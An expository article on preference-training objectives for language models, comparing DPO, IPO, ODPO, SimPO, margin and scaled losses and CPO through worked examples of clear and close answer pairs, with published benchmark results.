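# Preference-training objectives that use the strength and certainty of each preference: REBEL, robust DPO and margin methods

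## How comparisons become a training objective, and what a yes-or-no label leaves out

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards the answers that people judge better, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The training data is a set of comparisons in which a person, or a second language model acting as judge, reads a prompt with two answers and picks one. Each record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but seldom how close the choice was to a tie or how likely the annotator was to have clicked the wrong button.

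Developers often collect the strength of a preference and then discard it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes annotation forms with five or eight grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and notes that developers who used the eight-grade form still reduced it to a binary signal before training. Another common method takes several rated answers to one prompt and pairs the best with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, so the data set does not show whether their ratings were close or far apart.

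A family of training objectives, including REBEL, is designed to restore the information that a yes-or-no label leaves out. REBEL does this by fitting the model to differences between reward scores. We can see what these objectives change by comparing them with the standard objective on two invented pairs of answers. In the clear pair, one answer is right and the other is badly wrong, and about 95 people in 100 choose the right one. In the close pair, both answers are sound but one is slightly better organised, and about 60 people in 100 choose it.

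### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons, turns such percentages into scores. It assumes that every answer y has a score r(y), its reward, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

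The logistic function σ maps a reward gap of zero to a probability of one half and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The clear pair's 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 3.0, and the close pair's 0.60 to a gap of 0.4. The gap is measured in log-odds, so 3.0 means odds of about 20 to 1, and 0.4 means odds of about 3 to 2. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged because the gap stays the same.

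This assumption rules out cycles. If A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 3, then A must beat C by 6, so C cannot beat A. The model also doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute it to which person is asked, so a probability of 0.60 means that 60% of the people one might ask prefer the first answer. On that reading, the probability measures agreement, which need not be the same as how much better the answer is.

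Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them. They take a language model, attach a layer that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons. Write y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The result is a reward model, and it can score any answer, including answers that no person has compared with anything.

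### The reward objective and its KL penalty

The next step is to train the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution π over answers to a prompt. Simply maximising the reward would be a mistake, because the reward model is only an estimate and a policy can drift towards answers that it scores too highly. Developers therefore keep a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before preference training, and charge the policy for moving away from it. For one prompt the objective to maximise is

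E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref),

where the average runs over answers that the policy produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over those same answers of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two distributions agree. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. The number β sets the price per unit. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the penalty keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

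This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove the formula, we can solve it for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π, π_opt). The first term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_opt.

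For any two answers, the solution multiplies the reference policy's odds between them by exp(gap/β). With β at 1, the clear pair's odds rise by a factor of 20 and the close pair's by a factor of 1.5. With β at 2, the factors fall to 4.5 and 1.2. So the objective moves the policy further on clear pairs than on close ones, and the developer can shrink all the movements by raising β. Both properties depend on the reward gaps being finite.

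### Direct preference optimisation

The exact solution is of little direct use, because computing Z would mean summing over every possible text. For some years developers approached it with reinforcement learning: sample answers from the policy, score them with the reward model, nudge the policy, repeat. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reads the solution backwards and expresses the reward through the policy:

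r(y) = β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Now take two answers to the same prompt and subtract. The awkward term β log Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Put the policy under training in the place of π_opt, and what remains is a quantity that a computer can calculate from four log probabilities:

u = β log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)).

This is the implicit reward gap. It is the reward gap that would make the current policy optimal, and nearly every method in this literature is a different function of it. DPO puts u where the reward model's gap used to stand in the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives

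L(u) = −log σ(u).

Training starts with the policy as a copy of the reference, so u is zero for every pair. When β is 0.1, moving u from 0 to 3.0 multiplies the odds between the two answers by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The factor can be this large because the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of tokens, so small changes at each token compound.

The gap also doesn't show how high either probability is. Lambert points out that under DPO the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers often both fall, with the rejected one falling further. A loss that depends only on u can control the gap between two answers, but not which other answers gain the probability these two lose.

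### Why one label pulls towards an infinite gap

Suppose first that many people label the same pair and that a share p of them choose y⁺. The average DPO loss is then −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u). Its slope in u is σ(u) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(u) = p. This is at u = 0.4 for the close pair and u = 3.0 for the clear pair. With enough labels on every pair, DPO recovers the same gaps as the reward objective.

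Preference data sets rarely look like that. Most pairs carry only one label, so p is treated as 1, and the slope σ(u) − 1 is negative at every finite u. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap u grows. It is 0.69 at u = 0, 0.51 at u = 0.4 and 0.05 at u = 3.0, and it reaches zero only at infinity. The loss curve is the same for a close pair as for a clear one.

The gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy, also does not depend on how strong the preference behind the label is. For one pair, a training step raises log π(y⁺) and lowers log π(y⁻) with a strength of β times σ(−u). The weight σ(−u) is 0.50 at u = 0, 0.40 at u = 0.4 and 0.05 at u = 3.0. Rafailov and colleagues stress that the weight adapts to each example and is large when the policy orders the pair wrongly, while Lambert says that DPO treats all pairs with equal weight. Both are right, because the weight varies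 with the policy's current gap but is the same for every pair at a given gap. Training still pushes a close pair at 80% of the initial strength when the pair has reached its correct gap of 0.4.

The KL penalty is still there in principle, since β and the reference policy both appear in u. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who introduced the alternative objective IPO, argued that it stops restraining the policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap. With an infinite gap, the exact solution gives the rejected answer probability zero whatever the value of β. Moving all probability onto an answer y incurs a KL penalty of β times −log π_ref(y), which may be large but is finite, so an infinite reward outweighs it.

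This can happen even when the true preference is not unanimous. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer, which corresponds to a modest gap of 1.4. Three independent labels will still all favour that answer about half the time. A single label always looks unanimous, and 20% of the time it favours the less popular answer.

They also object that log-odds stretch the scale near certainty, an objection that would hold even with unlimited labels. Raising a preference probability from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about as much reward as raising it from 0.50 to 0.84, and it is not obvious that anyone wants to reward a policy equally for those two improvements.

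In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) correctly observe that the infinite-gap problem affects reward models as well as DPO, since both use the same loss. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the older pipeline still seemed to work because developers regularise reward models, which therefore underfit in practice. The scores stay finite, so the KL penalty in the later stage can counterbalance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

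This argument concerns the minimum of the loss, which lies at infinity, so no training run reaches it. Developers also stop early and use small learning rates. Because one network serves all prompts, two similar close pairs with opposite labels push it in opposite directions, which partly substitutes for labelling the same pair repeatedly. The argument is therefore best read as a claim about the direction in which training pushes the network, and experiments are needed to show how far a real run goes. But where the network can fit each pair separately, nothing in the labels would make it stop sooner on the close pair.

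### Three meanings of "confidence"

"Confidence" in a label can mean at least three different things here, and adjusting the loss for one can be wrong for another.

Preference strength is how much better the chosen answer is. A preference can be weak even when the labels and scores are reliable. If two biographies are identical except that one misspells the subject's name in a footnote, nearly everyone will choose the correct version, but someone rating the two out of ten might give them 8.0 and 7.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, near-unanimous choices imply a large reward gap, whereas the ratings show a small one.

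Label noise is the chance that a recorded preference points the wrong way. Suppose a fault in the annotation software swaps the two answers in one out of ten records for the clear pair. The preference is as strong as before, but the better answer now wins in only 86% of the records, which looks like a gap of 1.8 instead of 3.0. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses a model of this kind, in which a person's preference follows the Bradley-Terry probability and a separate random error then reverses the record with probability ε, which is below one half. Separating preference from error matters for the close pair, where 40% of people sincerely prefer the other answer. Their labels reflect real disagreement, and treating them as errors would make a close pair look like a clear one.

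Reward uncertainty is doubt about the reward gap itself. Suppose five reward models, trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points, score two answers to an obscure question in maritime law. Their gaps are −2, 1, 3, 5 and 8. The average is 3.0, the same as for the clear pair, but the wide spread makes it unreliable. On the close pair, the five gaps might all be near 0.4, which would make the small average reliable. No annotator has made a mistake in either case. The KL penalty gives some protection against this uncertainty, but only crudely, because β is the same for the obscure question as for the familiar one.

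A single yes-or-no label cannot separate the three. Even a choice rate is ambiguous. A rate of 86% could mean a reward gap of 1.8 with every choice recorded correctly, or a gap of 3.0 with one choice in ten recorded in reverse. Any method that goes beyond plain DPO therefore needs another input, such as a rating, a reward model's score, an assumed flip rate or a set of rewards the developer considers plausible.

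A loss can use the extra information in five basic ways. In the table, m is a margin, t is a target gap and w is a weight. The last column gives the value of u that minimises the loss for one labelled pair.

| Operation | Information used | Typical form | Where the loss is smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a margin | Preference strength | −log σ(u − m) | At infinity; a larger m raises the gap needed for the same loss |
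| Set a target gap | Preference strength | (u − t)² | At u = t, so overshooting costs as much as undershooting |
| Reweight the pair | Preference strength, or trust in the label | −w log σ(u) | At infinity; w changes only the size of each push |
| Correct for flips | An estimated rate of label noise | A combination of the losses for the recorded label and its reverse | Depends on the combination; the purpose is to offset wrong labels, not to match a reward gap |
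| Guard against the worst case | Reward uncertainty, or doubt about the data | The highest loss over a set of plausible rewards or data distributions | Depends on the underlying loss and on how wide the set is |

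## Adding a margin to the logistic loss

Subtracting a margin m from the gap inside the logistic loss shifts the loss curve to the right by m. For example, a pair with a margin of 3.0 has the same loss at a gap of 3.0 as it would have at a gap of zero without the margin. Meta gave stronger preferences larger margins when it trained a reward model in 2023, and other researchers soon did the same for policies.

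### Graded labels in Llama 2

For Llama 2, Meta's family of openly released language models, annotators chose the better of two answers and then graded it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tried two sets of margins for these grades, a small set (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which the helpfulness reward model scored the chosen answer higher.

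| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gain is largest, at 1.6 points, where the answers were easiest to tell apart. On near-ties, the large margins did slightly worse than no margin. The average changed by at most half a point, so the argument for the margin depends on Touvron and colleagues' view that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for the final model.

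Touvron and colleagues also found that margins pushed the scores on the test set towards the extremes, forming two separate clumps, and that larger margins had a stronger effect. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

The stretching occurs partly because the share of people choosing an answer already reflects the strength of the preference, and the margin counts that strength again. Suppose many people label each pair, and each label applies the pair's margin in favor of the chosen answer. Without a margin, the average loss is lowest at the true gaps of 3.0 for the clear pair and 0.4 for the close pair. Setting each margin equal to the true gap moves the minimum to about 5.9 and 0.5. For the policy, doubling a gap has the same effect on that pair as halving β.

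Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished as the data was scaled up, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One plausible reason is that a larger data set contains more pairs that resemble one another, so a plain loss can recover more of the preference strength without a margin. The mix of grades may also have mattered, since the margin for a near-tie is zero and the share of near-ties rose sharply during the Llama 2 project as the model improved.

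### Shifting a pair or weighting it

A developer who has grades can also put them outside the logarithm, as a weight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the two at NVIDIA. Write g for the gap between a reward model's two scores and m for the grade, which was 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They trained reward models with three losses:

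- regular: −log σ(g)
- margin: −log σ(g − m)
- scaled: −m log σ(g)

Three to five annotators graded most pairs, and their raw agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades for each pair. They discarded the tenth of pairs for which even those three grades were too far apart, as well as pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.88, and 6,766 pairs remained for training. The comparison therefore covers preferences whose direction was fairly certain and leaves out many of the near-ties on which Llama 2's large margins did badly.

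Wang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. They started some models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and others from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The last column of the table covers the second group.

| Loss | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Overall, from rating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
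| Regular | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin made no difference overall when training started from the instruction-tuned model, because a gain on safety offset losses on hard chat and reasoning. The rating model scored 93.0 before any preference training, and only the scaled loss improved on that score.

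The two placements differ because their gradients differ. A training step widens the gap with strength σ(−g) under the regular loss, σ(m − g) under the margin loss and m·σ(−g) under the scaled loss. The next table gives these strengths for the worked examples, using the true gaps of 3.0 and 0.4 as both margins and weights.

| Pair and loss | Gap 0 | Gap 0.4 | Gap 3.0 | Gap 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
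| Either pair, regular | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Clear pair, margin 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Close pair, margin 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| Clear pair, weight 3.0 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Close pair, weight 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Under the scaled loss, the push on the clear pair is 7.5 times as strong as the push on the close pair at every gap. Wang and colleagues liken this to sampling the stronger preferences more often. Under the margin loss, the push on the clear pair is only 1.6 times as strong at the start, but the ratio rises to about 13 once both gaps are wide. A margin therefore has its main effect late in training, when it keeps pushing on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

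The margin loss also needs grades on the right scale. A margin of 3 for "much better" sets a threshold at odds of 20 to 1, which the annotators never stated. Tripling all the margins changes how the loss treats the pairs relative to one another, whereas tripling all the weights only acts like a higher learning rate.

The differences nearly vanished when Wang and colleagues used the three losses to train policies, with the implicit reward gap u in place of g. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests whose answers a language model judges, the regular, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about three points. On AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a model as judge, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that scaled DPO performs best, but the differences between these scores are too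 small, given their uncertainty, to show which version is best.

### An offset for each pair: ODPO

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, had already put preference strength into DPO. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset Δ from the implicit reward gap:

L(u) = −log σ(u − Δ), with Δ = α·f(score(y⁺) − score(y⁻)).

The scores come from human ratings or an automatic classifier, and f is an increasing function. α scales the margin, so ODPO reduces to DPO when α is zero.

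They justify the formula with a model of noisy judgment. Suppose a judge sees each answer's implicit reward plus noise drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Call the noise G⁺ for the chosen answer and G⁻ for the rejected one. The chosen answer wins by more than Δ when u + G⁺ − G⁻ > Δ, or equivalently when G⁻ < G⁺ + a, where a = u − Δ.

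To find the probability, fix G⁺ for a moment and write t = e^(−G⁺). The chance that G⁻ is low enough is then exp(−t·e^(−a)). Across draws of G⁺, t follows an exponential distribution with density e^(−t), so the overall probability is

∫₀^∞ e^(−t) exp(−t·e^(−a)) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) = σ(u − Δ).

When Δ is zero, this is the Bradley-Terry probability. When Δ is positive, ODPO maximises the probability that the chosen answer wins by at least the offset. The two answers' probabilities of winning by that much add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that neither does. The proof shows what the loss means, but not what the offset should be.

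#### What the logarithmic offset does

In their main experiments Amini and colleagues set α to 1 and took the logarithm of the score difference. Calling that difference d, the loss simplifies to

−log σ(u − log d) = log(1 + d·e^(−u)).

When u is large, this is close to d·e^(−u), which is the plain DPO loss multiplied by d, so the logarithmic offset acts as a weight on pairs the policy has learned well. At the start of training, when u is zero, the strength of the push is d/(1 + d). That is 0.75 for the clear pair if its scores differ by 3.0, and 0.29 for the close pair if they differ by 0.4.

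The offset is negative whenever d is below 1, so ODPO then requires less of the policy than DPO does. The usual description of the method, that a better answer must win by a larger amount, makes this easy to miss. Amini and colleagues point out that ODPO matches an older technique, the softmax margin, only when the offset is never negative.

The first ODPO experiment trained GPT2-Large, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, and scored them with a sentiment classifier. Reviews classified as negative received a reward between 0 and 0.5, and those classified as positive received between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore differ by at most 0.5, which makes the offset −0.69 or lower. Two reviews with opposite sentiments differ by between 1 and 2, which gives an offset between 0 and 0.69. So ODPO slightly raised the threshold for pairs with opposite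 sentiments, but its main effect was to lower the threshold for pairs with the same sentiment. A pair whose scores differed by 0.01 started with a push of 0.01 instead of 0.50, so it had almost no effect on training.

#### Sentiment, toxicity and summaries

Amini and colleagues trained the review-writing models at 14 values of β, sampled twice from each, and plotted the share of positive reviews against the KL divergence from the starting model. A run is on the Pareto front if no other run is better on one measure without being worse on the other. ODPO produced all the runs on the front with 5,000 training pairs, 66% of them with 7,500, and all of them with 10,000. These shares don't measure how far ahead ODPO was.

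With the logarithm of the score difference as the offset, ODPO reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4. With the raw difference, which is always positive, it needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. This suggests that much of ODPO's advantage came from relaxing the requirement on pairs with close scores. When Amini and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1, larger values gave higher rewards but moved the policy further from its starting point.

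They next tried to make GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, less toxic, using prompts that tended to provoke toxic continuations. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half and produced every point on the front. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up, and ODPO's share of the front fell to 57%. If the rewards here were plain classifier probabilities, no two could differ by more than 1, so every offset was zero or negative. In that case, the result would support putting less emphasis on close pairs, but not requiring larger gaps on clear ones.

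The third task was to summarise Reddit posts. Human raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7, and Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the score difference as the offset. Because the scores are whole numbers, a one-point difference gives plain DPO and larger differences give positive offsets. GPT-4 compared ODPO's and DPO's summaries of 100 posts at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is, and preferred ODPO's in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of cases. With 100 posts, chance moves such a figure by about five points in either direction, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%. The evidence from this task is the weakest of the three, and it was the only task with human ratings and no negative offsets.

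### SimPO's fixed margin

A margin can also be the same for every pair. Meng, Xia and Chen did this in *SimPO* (2024), and changed the gap as well. Their loss is −log σ(v − γ), where

v = β·(log π(y⁺)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻)/|y⁻|),

|y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is a constant that the developer chooses. There is no reference policy.

Dividing an answer's log probability by its length gives an average per token. A 100-token answer with an average of −0.8 has a total of −80, while a 200-token answer with an average of −0.7 has a total of −140, so the shorter answer scores higher on the total but lower on the average. Without the division, a policy could widen the gap simply because the two answers differ in length.

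The units of the margin change too. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the sigmoid in the loss equals one half when the average per-token log-probabilities differ by 0.5. The typical token of the chosen answer is then about 1.6 times as probable as the typical token of the rejected one. This threshold is the same for the clear pair and the close pair, so SimPO does not account for preference strength. It also drops the KL penalty, and with it the link between the implicit gap and a reward. When SimPO beats DPO in later comparisons, its advantage therefore cannot be credited to the margin alone, because the two methods differ in three ways.

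### Why a margin is a minimum and not a target

Adding a margin does not stop DPO from pushing the gap towards infinity on a pair with one label. The slope of −log σ(u − m) is −σ(m − u), which is negative at every finite u for any margin. The scaled loss, ODPO and SimPO (with v in place of u) also have no finite minimum. When the clear pair's gap reaches its margin of 3.0, the loss is still 0.69, and training keeps widening the gap at half the maximum strength.

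A positive margin makes overshooting worse on close pairs. When the close pair reaches its correct gap, a margin of 0.4 raises the remaining push from 0.40 to 0.50. The logarithmic offset lowers it to 0.21, because log 0.4 is negative, but the push still widens the gap. Setting the margin equal to a measured reward gap therefore does not train the policy to match that gap. Later methods recompute the margin from the model's own scores during training or, like the DPO variant UNM-DPO, learn it from annotations.

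### The margin already inside DPO

Even plain DPO has a margin if we look at the policy's own probabilities instead of its change from the reference. Let q = log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻), and let q_ref be the same quantity for the reference policy. Then u = β(q − q_ref), and the DPO loss is

−log σ(βq − βq_ref).

So βq_ref acts as a margin on the policy's own log odds. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) highlights what happens when this margin is negative.

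Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer a log probability of −180 and the rejected answer −140. Then q_ref is −40, and with β at 0.1 the hidden margin is −4. If training raises q to −10, u reaches 3.0 and the push falls to 0.05, but the policy still gives the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the region where a policy has improved on the reference but still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. They argue that fading gradients can trap training there.

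They also claim a stronger result: that DPO and the older method with a separate reward model, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), have equivalent objectives only if, on every pair,

q_ref > −(true reward gap)/β.

In the example, the right-hand side is −30 for a clear pair, so the condition fails.

This theorem departs less from the original theory than it seems to. The exact solution of the reward objective has q = q_ref + gap/β, which is −10 in the example, and the DPO loss is minimised at the same q when the pair has enough labels. Both methods favour the rejected answer here because the KL penalty outweighs the reward. To show that the objectives diverge, Yang and colleagues use a pair with one certain label, on which DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap. But this also happens when their condition is satisfied, because the infinite-gap problem comes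 from using a single label, not from the sign of q_ref. They accept that the DPO algebra works for either sign, and that a negative q can be the optimal trade-off under RLHF.

The remaining practical question is whether training should stop learning from a pair while the policy still assigns the worse answer a higher probability. Yang and colleagues estimate that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs when Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the reference and β is 0.1. Two features of the measurement limit what we can conclude from it.

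- The average reward gap divided by β was only 0.20, which implies an average gap of 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, people would then choose the better answer 50.5% of the time. The reward scores were probably not in log-odds, and in that case the figure mostly counts pairs with a negative q_ref.
- Longer answers usually have lower total probabilities. A good long answer can therefore have a negative q_ref beside a poor short one, even if the model finds each of its tokens more likely.

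#### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues propose to correct the hidden margin. Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO) adds γ times the average of q over the training pairs to the reward objective, as a bonus for favouring chosen answers outright. The condition for the best policy then contains the reciprocals of that policy's own probabilities. These are unknown, so the method substitutes the reference's, and the loss becomes −log σ(u − m) with

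m = γ·(1/π_ref(y⁺) + 1/π_ref(y⁻)).

They prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model and with this substitution, a large enough γ makes q positive at the optimum for every training pair. The threshold depends on the unknown true reward gaps, and the pair that needs the largest γ determines it for the whole data set. A developer who uses a γ this large loses the original balance between reward and KL penalty on all the other pairs too. The formula also cannot be used on ordinary text without normalising the probabilities, for example by length, because an answer with a log probability of −180 would have a margin of at least γ·e¹⁸⁰.

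A variant called E-CPOC replaces the bonus with a requirement that q be at least γ on each pair. Without the smoothing that Yang and colleagues add, its margin is β·max(0, γ − q_ref). This raises the hidden margin to βγ on pairs where it was lower and leaves it unchanged on the others. E-CPOC needs no reward model and treats pairs more selectively than CPO does, but Yang and colleagues have not yet tested it.

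CPO did somewhat better than SimPO and DPO when each was used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO won 26.6% of comparisons after a correction for answer length, against 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6%, SimPO 30.0% and DPO 28.9%, though the confidence intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap.

The differences were much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference model by training it on the rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40% of the data. They used the rest for preference training. With a newer judge, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0%, against 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3% for CPO. These results support using a margin to protect against a bad reference model. But removing negative values does not fully explain CPO's advantage. With the ordinary reference model, a version of DPO that raised every negative q_ref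 to zero had a win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO. CPO was also sensitive to γ, and its win rate fell to about 26% when γ dropped from 0.25 to 0.15.

### When a low loss guarantees the right order

Developers minimise the logistic loss, but they often want a model that ranks the better answer first. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) ask when minimising the loss also ensures good ranking. They look for a consistency bound, which guarantees that if a model's loss is close to the best its class of models can reach, its share of wrongly ordered pairs is also close to the best.

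Their negative theorem makes three assumptions about the class of models. For any pair of answers, some model in the class ranks the pair correctly. The class includes a model that gives every answer the same score. For any small number ε, there is a pair of answers that no model in the class scores more than ε apart. The intended example is a pair of near-synonymous answers.

The proof puts all the data on such a pair. With ε at 0.01, the best possible logistic loss is about 0.688, and a model that scores everything equally has a loss of 0.693. The losses are almost the same, but only the model with the lower loss ranks the pair correctly, because a tie counts as an error when the second answer is better. As ε shrinks, the difference in loss approaches zero while the difference in ranking error stays at 1. No useful bound can therefore hold for every data distribution.

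This worst-case result does not show that DPO usually misranks answers. The third assumption is also more restrictive than it looks. It fails if a model can rank a pair correctly and scale up its outputs without limit, because the gap can then become arbitrarily large. The theorem therefore applies to models with bounded gaps, such as those whose developers limit how far fine-tuning can change the weights.

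Mohri and Zhong give an exception for the opposite case. Driving the DPO loss to zero does bring the ranking error to zero if the data consists of finitely many pairs with certain, non-contradictory labels, and the model can order them all correctly and scale its outputs freely. However, this requires the unlimited gap that causes trouble on close pairs, and the guarantee covers only pairs in the data.

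#### What a margin buys

A strict margin restores the guarantee. If every model in the class separates every pair by at least m, measured in the units of u, the excess ranking error is at most the excess logistic loss divided by m, apart from terms for the limits of the model class. But a neural network cannot meet this condition if its ranking of two answers reverses as the prompt changes gradually, because the gap between the answers must then pass through zero.

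Mohri and Zhong therefore move the margin into the loss, as ODPO does. Writing Φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) for the logistic loss, and leaving out the same terms for the model class, their bound is

excess ranking error ≤ (excess shifted loss)/Φ(−m) + A.

The extra term A measures how far the model class falls short of the margin. The divisor Φ(−m) is 0.69 with no margin, 0.91 with a margin of 0.4 and 3.05 with a margin of 3.0, so the first term looks better as m grows, although the shifted loss grows too. If the model can rank every pair correctly but cannot produce a gap above 1, A is 0.45, 0.48 and 0.70 at these three margins. A bound that allows 70% excess errors is of little use, so a margin helps only as far as the model can meet it.

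Mohri and Zhong's bound shows that a margin can be sufficient for consistency when the model can satisfy it. It does not show that a margin is necessary, although they present it as proof of that. On the near-synonymous pair from the negative theorem, every gap is about zero, so A is about 1 with or without a margin, and the bound is as uninformative as before.

They also compare losses that rise faster than the logistic one on badly ranked pairs. With a largest gap of 1 and a margin of 3, the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z)², lowers A to about 0.56, and the cubic version lowers it to 0.42. On noisy data, however, a loss that rises steeply on misranked pairs gives more influence to pairs whose labels are wrong. Losses that level off on misranked pairs are more robust to wrong labels, but their A approaches 1 as the margin grows.

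A uniform margin artificially separates near-identical answers, so Mohri and Zhong propose SA-DPO, with the loss −log σ(u − τD), where D is a distance between the two answers and τ sets the scale. D can be a difference in meaning computed from text embeddings (numerical representations of the answers), the number of edits between them, or the gap between a trusted reward model's scores. Their supporting theorem is for a loss that divides each pair's term by Φ(−τD). SA-DPO omits that division, so the guarantee does not carry over directly.

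Mohri and Zhong report that SA-DPO outperformed both DPO and SimPO on two public preference data sets, with a head-to-head win rate of 58.5% for answer quality. However, the margin's meaning depends on the choice of distance. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character and may have similar embeddings, yet one may be safe and the other dangerous. Two good poems on the same subject can differ greatly in wording even when readers barely prefer one to the other. Only the version based on reward gaps uses preference strength, and it needs reward scores, which DPO was designed to avoid.

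## Training towards a finite gap

Some losses are smallest at a finite gap, so training widens a pair's gap up to that target and narrows it if it overshoots. IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a replacement for DPO, gives every pair the same target. Later methods set a separate target for each pair from ratings, votes or a reward model's scores.

### IPO's constant target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues avoided infinite gaps by replacing log-odds with the preference probability. An answer's reward becomes its win rate, the probability that people prefer it to an answer drawn at random from the same source as the training data. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no reward gap can exceed 1, and the KL penalty still constrains the model even when every label is certain. The method is called identity preference optimisation because it leaves the probability unchanged.

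The exact solution of the reward objective still holds with win rates in place of rewards. For the best policy, the implicit reward gap u therefore equals the difference between the two answers' win rates. Nobody observes win rates directly, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a loss built from single labels has the same minimum on average. Each comparison enters that loss twice, once as recorded with a target of 1 and once in reverse with a target of 0:

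(u − 1)² + u² = 2(u − ½)² + ½.

The constants don't affect where the minimum lies, so the loss reduces to (u − ½)². The target for u is one half for every pair, whatever β is. β still controls how far the policy moves, because reaching the target means changing the log-odds between the two answers by 1/(2β). This change is 5 when β is 0.1 and 50 when β is 0.01.

A constant target can still produce different gaps if the comparisons overlap. Suppose the target is one half, and A beat B, A beat C and B beat C, once each. The three gaps cannot all be one half, because A's gap over C is the sum of the other two. The best compromise is one third for each neighbouring pair and two thirds for A over C. These gaps equal the differences in win rate, if we count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win.

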